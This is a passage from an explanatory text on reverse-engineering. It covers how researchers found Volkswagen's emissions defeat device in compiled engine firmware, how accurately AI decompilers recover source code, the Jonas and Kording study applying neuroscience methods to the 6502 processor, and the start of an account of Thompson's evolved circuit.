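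## Volkswagen's engine software: finding a hidden function in compiled code

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using a defeat device in its diesel cars, a function that weakens a car's emission controls in normal driving without a permitted reason. The researchers who examined the cars' engine software wanted to know how the device worked, which was a narrower question than the Maggie team's. They had no source code, only the compiled software that runs in the car and some technical documents that car enthusiasts had shared.

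### What compilation removes

When a compiler turns source code into machine code, it drops names and comments, much as synthesis does for a chip. Most types disappear too, as Koller and Schmidt (2026) explain in *REFORGE*. A type specifies whether four bytes hold a whole number, four letters or a memory address. A compiler can store some of this information in a separate debugging section, but manufacturers usually remove that section before release.

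Compilers that optimise for speed or size also change a program's structure. They copy short functions into the places that use them, merge identical pieces of code and delete anything that has no effect. Koller and Schmidt compiled 15 small programs at four levels of optimisation. The number of functions they could evaluate fell from 220 at the lowest level to 132 at the highest.

A decompiler works in the other direction. It splits machine code into instructions, traces how values move between them, rebuilds the loops and conditions, and prints the result as code resembling the programming language C. Two widely used decompilers are Ghidra, from the US National Security Agency, and the commercial Hex-Rays. The middle column below shows how Ghidra might print three lines of a program.

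| Library program | Decompiler's output | Cooling program |
|---|---|---|
| days_late = today - due_date | iVar1 = param_1 - param_2 | rise = temp_now - temp_start |
| if days_late > 30 | if 30 < iVar1 | if rise > 30 |
| fine = fine + 5 | param_3 = param_3 + 5 | fan_speed = fan_speed + 5 |

Compilation keeps the subtraction, the comparison and the numbers 30 and 5 but discards the names, so Ghidra generates new ones by rule. The "i" in iVar1, for example, marks a whole number that may be negative. The original program may have fined a late borrower or sped up a fan in a hot engine. Both versions can compile to the same instructions, so those three lines don't show which one the programmer wrote.

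A decompiler can often work out a value's type from how the program uses it, but its guesses at names are less reliable. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (Abusabha and Hwang, 2026) distinguishes two approaches to naming. Some tools apply fixed rules to familiar patterns, which gives sensible names but fails outside those patterns. Others use large collections of source code to learn which names programmers tend to use in similar places. Both give the name a programmer would probably have chosen, which may differ from the original.

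Decompilers can also get the logic wrong. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (Asjad, 2026) cites a test by Zou and colleagues that flagged about one in 20 functions (4,515 of about 93,000) as incorrectly decompiled by Ghidra.

### What no general procedure can decide

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, limits the automatic analysis of programs. It applies to questions about what programs do, not how their code is written. No general procedure can answer such a question correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

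No checker can always determine whether a program ever switches off a car's emission controls. If one existed, we could take any program P that has no access to the controls and add a final line that switches them off. The new program would switch off the controls if and only if P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such P finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can do that.

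The theorem applies to computers with unlimited memory. An engine controller has a fixed amount, so in principle someone could follow it through every possible state. In practice it has far too many states, which is also why Moore's bound was no use for Maggie.

Researchers can still analyse particular programs, because the theorem rules out only a single method that works on all of them. The developers of seL4, for example, found a proof for that one kernel. An automatic tool can also work without being correct every time. It may raise some false alarms, miss some cases or give an inconclusive result. The researchers who examined Volkswagen's software built such a tool, which looks for only one pattern of code.

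### Clean in the laboratory, dirty on the road

Regulators test a car's emissions on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a fixed speed profile. The main American city test, FTP-75, lasts about 31 minutes and covers 17.77 km. Regulators publish the profile so that any laboratory can repeat the test, but this also lets manufacturers know exactly what to expect.

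Contag, Li and colleagues (2017), in *How They Did It*, explain why a manufacturer might want a diesel engine to behave differently on the road. Sending some of the exhaust back through the engine greatly reduces nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, but produces more soot, which fills up the filter that traps it. They cite a complaint by New York's attorney general alleging that Volkswagen's filter would last only 50,000 miles in normal use, not the required 120,000.

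The laboratory measurements were accurate. Volkswagen's cars met the limit during the test because their emission controls were fully working. In March 2014 researchers at West Virginia University published measurements of the same cars on the road, in a study for the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT). Some of the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road than on the dynamometer. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (2017) reports emissions of up to 40 times the American limit.

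Both kinds of test treated the car as a black box, without examining its software. The road measurements revealed a problem but not its cause. According to the Department of Justice, Volkswagen employees took advantage of this for more than 18 months by giving regulators data meant to suggest innocent mechanical faults.

A large difference between laboratory and road emissions does not prove that a manufacturer cheated. After the scandal broke, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models on the road. According to a University of Michigan article, about 90% exceeded the limit they had met in the laboratory, and average emissions were more than six times the standard. Other manufacturers had not hidden their software but argued that it fell under exemptions in the rules, such as one for protecting the engine. In July 2026 five carmakers, including Mercedes and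 Ford, won most of the first stage of a British case over such software. Gulf News' *Major carmakers escape most dieselgate claims in UK trial* reports that the court found limited breaches and that compensation was still under review.

### How the software recognised a test

Contag and colleagues studied the EDC17, a Bosch control unit used in every car implicated in the Volkswagen scandal. The unit reads the engine's sensors many times a second and calculates how much fuel to inject and how much exhaust to recirculate. Its software, called firmware, stores a value that is 1 in test mode and 0 in road mode.

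In one version that they examined in detail, the car entered test mode if it met these conditions when the engine started:

- the coolant, fuel and oil were all between −50 and 140 °C;
- the air pressure was at least 795 hectopascals, which is normal at about 2,000 metres above sea level.

Almost every journey begins this way, so the software almost always started in test mode. It then checked for signs that the car was not being tested. It could leave test mode when a set time had passed since the driver first pressed the accelerator far enough, or when the engine had turned more than a set number of times.

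From May 2007 some versions of the software also compared the distance travelled with the time elapsed. Each pair of stored curves gave the shortest and longest distance a car could have covered at each moment of a particular test. If a pair allowed between 4 and 6 km after ten minutes, for example, a car that had travelled 8 km by then could not be following that test, and the software would rule the test out for the rest of the journey. The car left test mode once the software had ruled out every test. Early versions had five pairs of curves, and by 2009 some had seven.

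The software started in test mode and left it only on evidence that the car was not being tested. Mistaking a test for an ordinary journey could make the car fail, while the opposite mistake only made it run cleanly for longer. General Motors had used a cruder version of the same idea in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so the engine software treated its use as a sign of real driving and allowed higher carbon monoxide emissions.

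In road mode, the Volkswagen software could use different settings for fuel injection and exhaust recirculation. A June 2005 document lists two parts of the engine software that used the test-mode value, and a July 2009 document lists ten.

Four software versions for the Passat, apparently released on 3 December 2014, also checked the steering wheel's angle, which a driver has no reason to change on a dynamometer. By then California's regulator was already investigating Volkswagen's emissions.

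### What the documents added

Machine code refers to a quantity such as oil temperature only by its address in memory. Contag and colleagues connected many addresses to quantities using two kinds of document. Bosch's function sheets describe each part of the software in diagrams and German text. Label files give each listed address a name, a short description and often the units. Carmakers' engineers use both to adjust Bosch's software for a particular model, and some copies reach enthusiasts who modify their cars for more power.

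One label describes the byte of memory that holds 1 or 0 as the "status of the acoustic condition". The function sheet calls the whole test-recognition block the "customer-specific acoustic condition", where the customer is the carmaker. The software uses the byte's value to read a table that another label describes as an "exhaust strategy". So the documents show that a function named for sound also controlled exhaust.

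That name may have been an accurate description at first rather than a disguise. Contag and colleagues infer from it, and from its first use, that Bosch's customers originally used the condition to change how the engine injected fuel, which affects the noise of a diesel engine. If so, nobody changed the name when the function took on another purpose. An analyst who trusted the label would have missed the test recognition, but finding everything the function affected would have been much harder from the code alone.

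Contag and colleagues had not received the documents from Bosch, so they could not be certain the documents were genuine. The function sheets carried Bosch's copyright notice and showed no signs of alteration. More importantly, the logic in the sheets matched the machine code in the parts the researchers checked, including the acoustic condition, so their account of the mechanism does not rest on the documents alone.

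The Fiat 500X, which used the same Bosch control unit, had much more revealing labels. Its software contained two schedules for cleaning the part of the exhaust system that stores nitrogen oxides. The function sheet labels one "homologation", the official approval of a car for sale, and the other "real driving". The homologation schedule could start a cleaning only in the first 1,600 seconds (26 minutes and 40 seconds) after the engine started. The real-driving schedule cleaned less often. Without the labels, an analyst would have found only a timer with an odd limit. Fiat Chrysler had said in February 2016 that its diesel cars had no mechanism for detecting a laboratory test. A timer does not detect one the way Volkswagen's curves did.

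### Searching 926 versions of the firmware

Contag and colleagues then wrote a program, CurveDiff, to look for Volkswagen's method in other versions of the firmware. The program examined the code without running it, because they could not easily imitate the control unit on another computer.

The firmware has a standard function that reads a value off a stored curve. CurveDiff finds every use of this function and looks for pairs that take the same input but use different curves, where the firmware then checks whether a third value lies between the two results. In the defeat device, the input is time and the third value is distance. CurveDiff extracts the curves and compares them with published emissions tests. It needs no labels from documentation, so a carmaker could not dismiss a match by disputing the documents.

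| Result | Versions |
|---|---|
| Examined | 926 |
| Contained a potential defeat device | 406 |
| Test mode could affect exhaust recirculation | at least 268 |
| Stored settings confirmed that it did | 247 |

Most of the files came from Volkswagen's website for repair shops, and the rest came from enthusiasts. They did not come from a random sample of cars, so 406 out of 926 is weak evidence of how many cars on the road had the device.

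CurveDiff's findings are only "potential" because it detects code that compares a journey with a test, but the settings decide whether the comparison has any effect. In six versions for the Amarok pickup from April 2013, the comparison was switched off. Of the 363 versions with a known model and date, 69 date from October 2015 or later, after the EPA's accusation. Finding the code in those versions does not by itself show that they still weakened the emission controls.

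CurveDiff may have missed other defeat devices. It analyzes one function at a time, so it could miss a comparison spread across several functions. It also cannot find a simple timer. Contag and colleagues found the one in the Fiat by reading the function sheet and the firmware themselves. For some of Volkswagen's curves, they found no matching official test.

### What the code could not establish

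The machine code and its stored settings prove that many of these engines used different settings when a journey matched an official test. The curves match the published tests so closely that they are hard to explain except as an attempt to recognise those tests. The code cannot show who asked for this or who knew how Volkswagen would use it.

The code alone cannot show that the software was illegal. Most cars adjust their emission controls by software, for instance to climb a steep hill, according to Scientific American. An ICCT (2016) briefing explains that American rules require manufacturers to list and justify every such function when they apply for approval. Investigators therefore had to compare the software with both the law and what Volkswagen had told the EPA.

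The criminal case provided evidence about people's decisions. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006. When they realised that it could not both meet the new emissions limits and attract enough buyers, they decided to cheat the test with software. James Liang, one of the engineers, admitted this in a plea agreement reproduced by the human-rights organisation Derechos. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in March 2017, and the department's *Volkswagen AG Sentenced in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* records that the court accepted a penalty of $2.8 billion.

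The same case explains the steering-wheel check. Parts in some diesel cars began to fail around 2012, and Volkswagen's engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode, which put more stress on the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched to test mode only when they recognised a test, and they added the steering check to make recognition more reliable. Volkswagen told regulators and customers that the update improved durability and emissions. Someone reading only the machine code could find the check but would not learn that part failures had led to it.

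It is harder to tell from the files who outside Volkswagen was responsible. Contag and colleagues found no evidence that carmakers wrote any of the code, and strong evidence that Bosch created both defeat devices, which Volkswagen and Fiat then enabled. Their evidence was the code and Bosch's copyright notices. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen* also names the engineering firm IAV, which they do not mention. IAV agreed to plead guilty and pay $35 million for helping to design, test and implement the cheating software. Both accounts can be true, since one company can write code to another's requirements, but a list of participants based only on the copyright notices would have been incomplete.

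Courts have not yet settled who knew about the software. The charges that the US Department of Justice announced against six Volkswagen executives and employees in 2017 were allegations at the time. ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026) reports that in October 2026 a German appeal court overturned a 2021 settlement between Volkswagen and Rupert Stadler, the former head of Audi, over his liability. Autohaus' *VW-Dieselskandal*, which covers the restart of a German fraud trial, describes responsibility as still unresolved.

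### How well AI recovers source code

Since 2024, researchers have built many decompilers around large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Some read machine instructions directly. Others rewrite an ordinary decompiler's output, replacing names such as iVar1 and tidying the structure.

In *Are LLMs Reliable at Source Code Recovery?*, Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest comparison of these systems so far. They compiled each of 500 C functions for nine types of processor, at five levels of optimisation, with and without the debugging names, for a total of 45,000 test cases. They checked whether other code could call the recovered function, whether it gave the right outputs on a set of test inputs, and whether recompiling it produced the original machine code.

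| System | Can be called | Passes the tests | Same machine code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent4Decompile | 64% | 58% | 22% |
| FidelityGPT | 47% | 35% | 17% |
| SK2Decompile | 53% | 33% | 19% |
| LLM4Decompile, from Ghidra's output | 42% | 26% | 14% |
| LLM4Decompile, from machine instructions | 14% | 5% | 4% |

Agent4Decompile did best because it compiles and runs its own attempts and uses the errors to correct them. Results got worse as the compiler optimised more heavily. In a smaller test, one model recovered working C on its first attempt in 47% of cases, but succeeded in only 1 to 13% when the original was in C++, Go, Rust, Fortran or Ada. Much of the C++ and Rust code compiled but took its inputs in the wrong form.

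These figures probably understate what AI could do by late 2026. Kohli and colleagues ran Agent4Decompile and FidelityGPT with a freely available model of 31 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial models. When they replaced a 12-billion-parameter model with this one in a simple system, the system passed the tests 37% more often. However, the 500 functions come from a public collection that may have been in the models' training data, which could have raised the figures.

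A recovered function can also pass all its tests and still behave differently from the original. In *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, Liu, Raff and Micinski (2026) generated many more inputs for each function by automatically exploring the original program. Of 12,133 recovered functions that had passed every benchmark test, 4.9% behaved differently from the original on at least one new input.

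One of their examples is a program that converts a position number into a column and a row in an image. The image is divided into vertical bands six columns wide, though the last band may be narrower. The original program stores the normal width and the current band's width separately, but SK2Decompile's version uses one variable for both. That version passed all ten supplied tests because none reached the last band. For position 100 in an image 16 wide and 8 high, the original gives column 12, row 6, while SK2Decompile's version gives column 8, row −2.

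Liu and colleagues also tested 291 functions from real software projects. Ghidra's output compiled for 75% of them, and LLM4Decompile raised this to 90%. But the share that compiled and matched the original on every input fell from 74% to 62%. The drop was smaller for the more cautious systems. For one that mostly edited Ghidra's text in place, the share was 69%.

Much of the damage seems to come from models inventing details that the machine code lacks. Where Hex-Rays prints an expression meaning "the four bytes that start 40 bytes after this address", a model may write something like "order.price", supplying the name and type itself. On the real projects, 53% of compiled functions with such inventions behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without. Liu and colleagues do not claim that the inventions cause the errors, because harder functions may lead to more of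 both.

This is a particular problem for debugging. LLM4Decompile produced code that compiled for 183 of a second set of 287 functions with known security faults. In 25 of those 183, an input that crashed the original function did not crash the recovered version, so someone looking for the fault in the recovered code would not have found it.

### Names and intent

Koller and Schmidt asked seven AI models to name functions from Ghidra's output. The models reproduced the original name in only 1.9 to 7.1% of cases, and more than half of their first choices shared no word with it. Some of these were still good names, such as "matrix multiplication" for a function called "mat_multiply". A second scoring method suggested that about one in seven of the apparent failures was a good answer worded differently. Koller and Schmidt offer the scores only as an illustration, because the models all date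 from 2025 or earlier and the test programs were small and artificial.

Asjad tried to find out where the names come from. He had Claude Sonnet 5 rewrite Ghidra's output for 25 textbook functions and for 20 new ones that no model could have seen in training. Another model rated the original output 1.46 out of 5 for usefulness and the rewritten version 4.89. Claude's names were closer to the programmer's than chance would explain, even for the unseen functions.

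Asjad then scrambled the variables in Ghidra's output, so that a loop might set one variable, test a second and increase a third. The names the model suggested were about as accurate as before, and the result still read well. A model from another company behaved the same way. So little of the models' accuracy came from following each value through the program, as a careful analyst would to work out what a variable is for.

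The models may still have worked from the code rather than only from memory, because scrambling left the arithmetic, the comparisons, the constants and the shape of each loop in place. The experiment also used too few functions to detect a small effect. But a reader of the rewritten code cannot tell whether a model based a name on evidence or on familiarity. Efe and colleagues met a similar problem with circuits, when a model recovered a well-known design but failed on an altered copy.

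For the three-line example, a model might suggest "days_late" because programs often compare numbers of days with 30. That guess would be sensible, but wrong if the program controlled a fan. Reading more of the program could show which is right, for instance if the first value came from a temperature sensor. Contag and colleagues similarly identified Volkswagen's curves by matching them with emissions tests that regulators had published.

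An AI model that knew those tests might recognise the curves too, but the benchmarks do not measure this. Kohli and colleagues counted 53 different measures in 22 papers on AI decompilation and sorted them into six groups. The groups cover whether the recovered code compiles, how readable it is, and how closely its text, structure, meaning and behaviour match the original, but none covers why somebody wrote the program.

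## The 6502 processor: complete wiring analysed with the methods of neuroscience

The people who analysed Maggie and Volkswagen's software knew how engineers usually build such things, but biologists have no such knowledge about cells, because nobody designed them. In *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002), the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked how well his field's methods would work on a broken radio. He imagined biologists obtaining many identical radios, shooting them at close range with metal particles and noting which damaged parts went with which faults. For Lazebnik, understanding a system meant being able to repair it. A list of parts whose loss silences a radio is not enough for that, because it doesn't show what each part should do.

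In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, Brown (2014) tells a similar story about a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. A neuropsychologist finds that all the computers with a faulty display have a damaged video card. She correctly concludes that the display needs the card, but she doesn't know how the card works.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied common methods of neuroscience to the 6502, a processor from 1975. Engineers understand this chip completely, so its known design could serve as ground truth for judging the methods.

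### How the netlist was recovered

Versions of the 6502 ran the Apple II, the Commodore 64 and the Atari 2600 games console. According to *The MOS 6502 and the Best Layout Guy in the World* (Cox, 2011), the original paper designs are long gone, so Greg James, Barry Silverman and Brian Silverman recovered the circuit from the chip itself in the Visual6502 project.

NESdev Wiki's *Photos of MOS 6502D* describes how the team photographed the chip's surface in 2009, removed the upper layers, photographed the silicon underneath and lined up the two images. The team traced the shapes in each layer, partly by hand and partly with software, and converted them into a netlist of 3,510 transistors. The photographs did not show another 1,018 transistors, so the team inferred them from the surrounding circuit. Each of these holds a wire at a high voltage unless something pulls it low.

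The team did the same for the chip that produced the Atari's picture, simulated the two chips together and ran real Atari games. James, Silverman and Silverman (2010) report in *Visualizing a Classic CPU in Action* that their model of the 6502 was correct as soon as they finished tracing it. Cox adds that they made eight errors in about 20,000 components and caught them all while tracing. Running games cannot prove that a netlist is perfect, for the same reason that recordings could not prove it for Maggie, but a serious mistake would probably have stopped the games from working.

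### What Jonas and Kording were looking for

Jonas and Kording simulated the first ten seconds of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Nobody played the games, because the simulation ran at about a thousandth of the real chip's speed and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware for the controls.

They hoped to arrive at the explanation that engineering students learn, in which a processor reads an instruction from memory and a decoder turns it into signals that switch other parts on and off. These parts include registers, which each hold one number, and an arithmetic unit, which contains adders.

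### Grouping transistors by their wiring

The first method used only the netlist. In an earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), Jonas and Kording developed software that sorts neurons into types by what they connect to and how far away those connections are. They tried it on the part of the 6502 that contains the X, Y and S registers.

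The software found several types of transistor that a chip designer would recognise. One type stores digits in time with the chip's clock. Two others mostly form inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and vice versa. Another type controls when the three registers send or receive numbers over shared wires.

These groups are real, although the transistors are physically all of one kind and differ only in how they are connected. The software showed which transistors were alike, but not that the region stores three numbers. To find out what each group did, Jonas and Kording needed the chip's schematics. The 2014 paper presented the result as a success. By 2017, Jonas and Kording called it "superficially impressive" and nowhere near an understanding of the processor.

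### Disabling one transistor at a time

Neuroscientists often study what an animal or patient can no longer do after damage to part of the brain, called a lesion. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent for each transistor by forcing it permanently on, although they describe this as removing it. They counted a game as failed if it never drew a complete picture.

| Effect of the fault | Transistors |
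|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

(The published numbers add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors in the netlist.)

Some faults stopped only Donkey Kong, so that game needs transistors that the other two games can start without. These transistors are not specialised for Donkey Kong, though a researcher who found the same pattern in a brain might announce the discovery of "Donkey Kong transistors". The 6502 went on sale six years before Donkey Kong appeared, so its designers cannot have included a part for it. The game is a list of instructions stored in a cartridge, and the processor carries out whatever instructions it reads.

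Suppose the processor uses a particular transistor only for subtraction. Donkey Kong might subtract before drawing its first picture, while the other two games subtract only later. If the experimenter stopped each game at its first picture, a fault in that transistor would appear to affect only Donkey Kong. If the experimenter waited for the hundredth picture, all three games might fail. A fourth game that subtracted early would also fail before its first picture. The transistor does the same job in every game, and it looks specific to Donkey Kong only because of the choice of games and stopping point.

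The 1,565 transistors whose faults had no effect may still be needed. Some may serve instructions that none of the games uses while starting up. Others may already be on whenever their state matters, so forcing them on changes nothing.

### Recording the chip's activity

For the remaining experiments, Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on as a spike, the brief electrical pulse that a neuron sends.

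A tuning curve shows how strongly a neuron responds to different values of something, such as the brightness of a light. For each transistor, Jonas and Kording plotted how often it switched just before a pixel appeared against the brightness of that pixel. A few transistors seemed to be tuned to particular levels of brightness, but the five they illustrate have no direct part in setting it. Jonas and Kording think the curves probably reflect different stages of the game. For example, a transistor that switches often while the screen is mostly dark will seem to be tuned to darkness.

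Among 64 transistors compared while the 6502 ran Space Invaders, most pairs showed little or no correlation in their timing. Yet the number that switched together was very different from what independent transistors would produce. Neuroscientists have found the same combination in groups of neurons and often treat it as a clue to how neurons interact. In the 6502 it comes from simple switches joined by wires, so it is weak evidence for any particular kind of interaction.

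An electrode in the brain often picks up the combined activity of many nearby neurons. Jonas and Kording imitated this by averaging the switching within each of several regions of the chip. Each region had its own rhythms, and slow changes were stronger than fast ones in roughly the proportions seen in brains. Some researchers regard that pattern as a sign that a brain is balanced between order and disorder. In the 6502, the rhythms are by-products of the instructions it is running, and there is no such balance.

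**Granger causality** tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another region's future activity, beyond what the second region's own past predicts. Despite its name, it measures prediction, not cause. If a third part sends a signal that reaches one region slightly before another, the first region's activity can help predict the second's without affecting it. Jonas and Kording used a version that accounts for the other recorded regions but not for unrecorded parts.

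| What the method suggested | What the design shows |
|---|---|
| The decoder affects the status bits, which include the flags | Correct |
| The registers affect the accumulator, the main register for arithmetic | Correct |
| Two parts of the decoder affect each other (Donkey Kong) | Wrong: they work independently |
| The accumulator does not affect the other registers (Pitfall) | Wrong: it does |

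Someone without the design would have had no way to tell which of these four results to believe.

**Dimensionality reduction.** The last method looked for a few shared patterns in the activity of all 3,510 transistors. It approximates the activity of transistor i at time t as

aᵢ(t) ≈ wᵢ₁h₁(t) + wᵢ₂h₂(t) + … + wᵢ₆h₆(t),

where each h is a pattern over time, each w is the weight of that pattern for the transistor, and none of the numbers is negative. Jonas and Kording compared the six patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Two closely followed the two phases of the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it.

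These signals are real and important parts of the design, but Jonas and Kording could identify them only because they had a list of known signals to compare with. They also chose six patterns because that number was the easiest to interpret, and they showed the clearest of 150 possible matches. The patterns show that the chip has a clock and uses memory, which is true of almost any processor, but not what it does with the numbers it reads.

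### Objections and replies

Neuroscientists disagreed about the work before it was published. Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016) reports that when Jonas presented it at a workshop, some people said they had had the same idea, while others accused him of attacking a straw man.

Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". He pointed out that a brain has many circuits that can take over when others fail, and that it rewires itself as it learns. In a brain "the software is the hardware", whereas a processor's software is separate from its hardware.

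Jonas and Kording accept that processors and brains differ and that people should be cautious about generalising from one to the other. But they argue that many of the differences make the chip easier to study. It has only one kind of transistor, which always responds in the same way, and an experimenter can record or change any part of the simulation. They therefore see little reason to trust a method on the brain if it fails on the chip.

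That is a good argument about Granger causality, which is supposed to work on signals from any source, but it is less convincing about lesions. A general-purpose processor cannot have a part for one game, but a brain could well have cells that specialise in recognising faces, because evolution and learning have shaped its wiring for particular tasks. The 6502 shows that a lesion can affect one behaviour and spare others even when no part is specialised for that behaviour. Researchers therefore need further evidence before they claim specialisation, though this doesn't mean that lesion studies of the brain are wrong.

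Loading three games is also a poor way to find out what a processor's parts do. Each game uses many operations at once, and the data cover only what the games do while starting. Jonas and Kording concede that the lesions could have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. They could have written a program to do that, but kept to the games because experimenters can't make an animal's brain run just one operation.

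However, experimenters can come closer to this than Jonas and Kording did with the games. In *PLOS Science Wednesday* (2017), an online question session with the two researchers, a graduate student observed that a lesion in a monkey might disrupt reaching but leave grasping intact. The closest equivalent on the 6502, which Jonas and Kording did not try, would be to compare two programs that differ in a single instruction.

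Another criticism is that Jonas and Kording applied standard methods without any hypothesis about how the chip worked. They largely agree, and write that if they had known that processors contain adders, they could have searched for one. They were arguing against the hope that enough data and clever software would make such hypotheses unnecessary. Kording said in the question session that neuroscience needs better theories, experiments that separate one behaviour from others, and methods of analysis suited to the brain's complexity.

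Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Science News that he did not necessarily disagree that current methods might never explain how the brain computes, but he still expected the right dataset to be useful.

### What engineers worked out from the same chip

Engineers have had much more success with the Visual6502 netlist. Cox describes a talk in which Michael Steil used the netlist to explain undocumented features of the chip. NESdev Wiki's *MOS 6502* lists further analyses, including one of how the processor handles instructions that the manufacturer never supported.

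Ken Shirriff, who later read the Pentium's division table, gave a small example in *The 6502 microprocessor chip* (2013). Like the Pentium, the 6502 has an overflow flag, which marks a sum too large for the signed reading. Shirriff traced the flag to three gates. Their inputs come from the leftmost digits of the two numbers, A₇ and B₇, and from the carry into that column, C₆. The circuit is equivalent to this rule:

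overflow = (not A₇ and not B₇ and C₆) or (A₇ and B₇ and not C₆).

When the 8-bit adder adds 100 and 100, both leftmost digits are 0 and a carry arrives from the column to the right. This satisfies the first half of the rule, so the circuit sets the flag to 1. That is correct because the output, read as a signed number, is −56 instead of 200.

Anyone who knows how transistors work could derive the rule from the wiring, but understanding why a designer would want it also requires knowing two's complement, in which a leftmost 1 marks a negative number. The first half of the rule detects two positive numbers with a negative sum, and the second half detects two negative numbers with a positive sum. Shirriff already knew this convention and knew that processors have a flag for such cases. Jonas and Kording did too, but the methods they were testing could not use that knowledge.

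The engineers also had help from outside the wiring. NESdev Wiki's *The ChipSim Simulator* explains that the simulator can reproduce the chip's behaviour from just a list of transistors and their connections. To be useful, it also needs the names of the pins (the chip's external connections) and preferably of some internal wires. Without those names, an observer could watch every voltage in the chip and not know which wires carried an instruction.

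### Later tests

Jonas and Kording judged success by comparing their results with a textbook account of a processor, but they had no formal way to measure how close they came. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) responds to both their paper and Lazebnik's by defining reverse-engineering as faithful summary, which means that an explanation must represent the computation accurately and concisely. The full netlist of the 6502 is accurate but too long to meet this definition, and the description "it runs games" leaves out the computation. Efe and colleagues later required the circuits they recovered to meet both criteria.

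*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes artificial neural networks as a test system closer to the brain than a processor is. It acknowledges that there is no agreed account of how these networks work, so a researcher who applied a method to one would have nothing definite to check the results against.

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) used the 6502 again as a test case in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*. They compared more than 30 ways of scoring an explanation, using ten types of system with known explanations. The others included a gas and a logic circuit. They also made deliberately wrong versions of the explanations to see which scores would detect them.

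Their preferred score treats an explanation as a simpler machine that should behave like the real one. The experimenter sets a value in the simple machine, makes the matching change in the detailed one, runs both and compares the results. The experimenter also disturbs the parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation, which should make no difference.

Researchers compared descriptions of the 6502 at the level of transistors, gates, and the effect of each instruction on the registers. They created a mismatch by holding the leftmost binary digit of the accumulator at 0 in the lower-level description. If an instruction should put 200 in the accumulator, the faulty version holds 72, because it loses the digit worth 128. Numbers from 0 to 127 are unaffected, so a test that used only those numbers would miss the fault. A number chosen at random from 0 to 255 has an even chance of exposing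 it.

Across the ten types of system, only scores based on such interventions reliably separated right explanations from wrong ones, and about 30 interventions were enough for most systems. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the other scores, because Méloux and colleagues also built six special cases in which the wrong explanation looked right to a passive observer or failed only under particular interventions. They also designed the tests and the score that performed best. The general result still makes sense, because mechanisms that produce the same recordings, like the two counters, can respond differently when someone changes a part.

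The 2017 lesions were also interventions, but they were made without an explanation that predicted what each one should do, so they produced a list of effects. Méloux and colleagues tested complete explanations that engineers had already written, and did so on single instructions, much as Jonas and Kording had said would help. Their results support a remark in the 2017 paper that a hypothesis about the right structure would be fairly easy to test, but they do not show how to find one. Too many explanations may also score well enough to be accepted. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports 114,230 valid interpretations of one small neural network that had learned a single logical function.

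Recent tools for recovering circuits do search for structure, with mixed results on processors. The software for Maggie could confirm hardly any arithmetic in one processor, while Efe and colleagues' language-model system once recovered part of another. Both tools rely on knowledge of how people design circuits. The first looks for adders and registers, and the second uses models trained on published code.

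### Wiring data or methods?

The 2017 analysis failed mainly because of its methods and experiments. The netlist contained enough information to run the games, and engineers used it to explain parts of the chip that the manufacturer had never documented. Recording the same three games for longer would have changed little, because the recordings already covered every transistor. Jonas and Kording were therefore right to doubt that more data would be enough, at least for the methods they tried. Their results are much weaker evidence of what a neuroscientist could learn by designing simple programs and looking for particular circuits.

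Wiring data has limits, even for a chip. The netlist could reproduce the 6502's behaviour only because the Visual6502 team knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. Neuroscientists with a map of a brain's wiring often lack that information about its neurons. The netlist also leaves out the contents of memory. An analyst with only the processor's wiring could work out how it adds two numbers, but could not find the program for Donkey Kong, which was stored in the cartridge.

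## An evolved circuit and the fly brain: wiring with no designer

The Visual6502 team could run Atari games from a netlist because the 6502's designers had used every transistor as a simple switch. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit that follows no such rule, by trying random configurations of a chip and building on those that did best. He knew every setting of the finished circuit, yet three years later he could explain only part of how it worked. Nervous systems also arose by selection, and biologists who map their wiring face a similar problem.

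### A circuit bred to tell two tones apart

In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used an FPGA, the same type of chip as Maggie. He worked with a corner of 10 × 10 cells. Each cell can compute a simple logical function and exchange signals with its four neighbours. A string of 1,800 bits sets what each cell does and how the cells connect.

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, giving a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock to time the input would have made this easy, but Thompson provided none. Each cell responds in a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of either tone lasts at least tens of thousands of times as long.

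He began with 50 random strings. A computer loaded each one into the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone, and calculated a score:

score = |average output at 1 kHz − average output at 10 kHz|,

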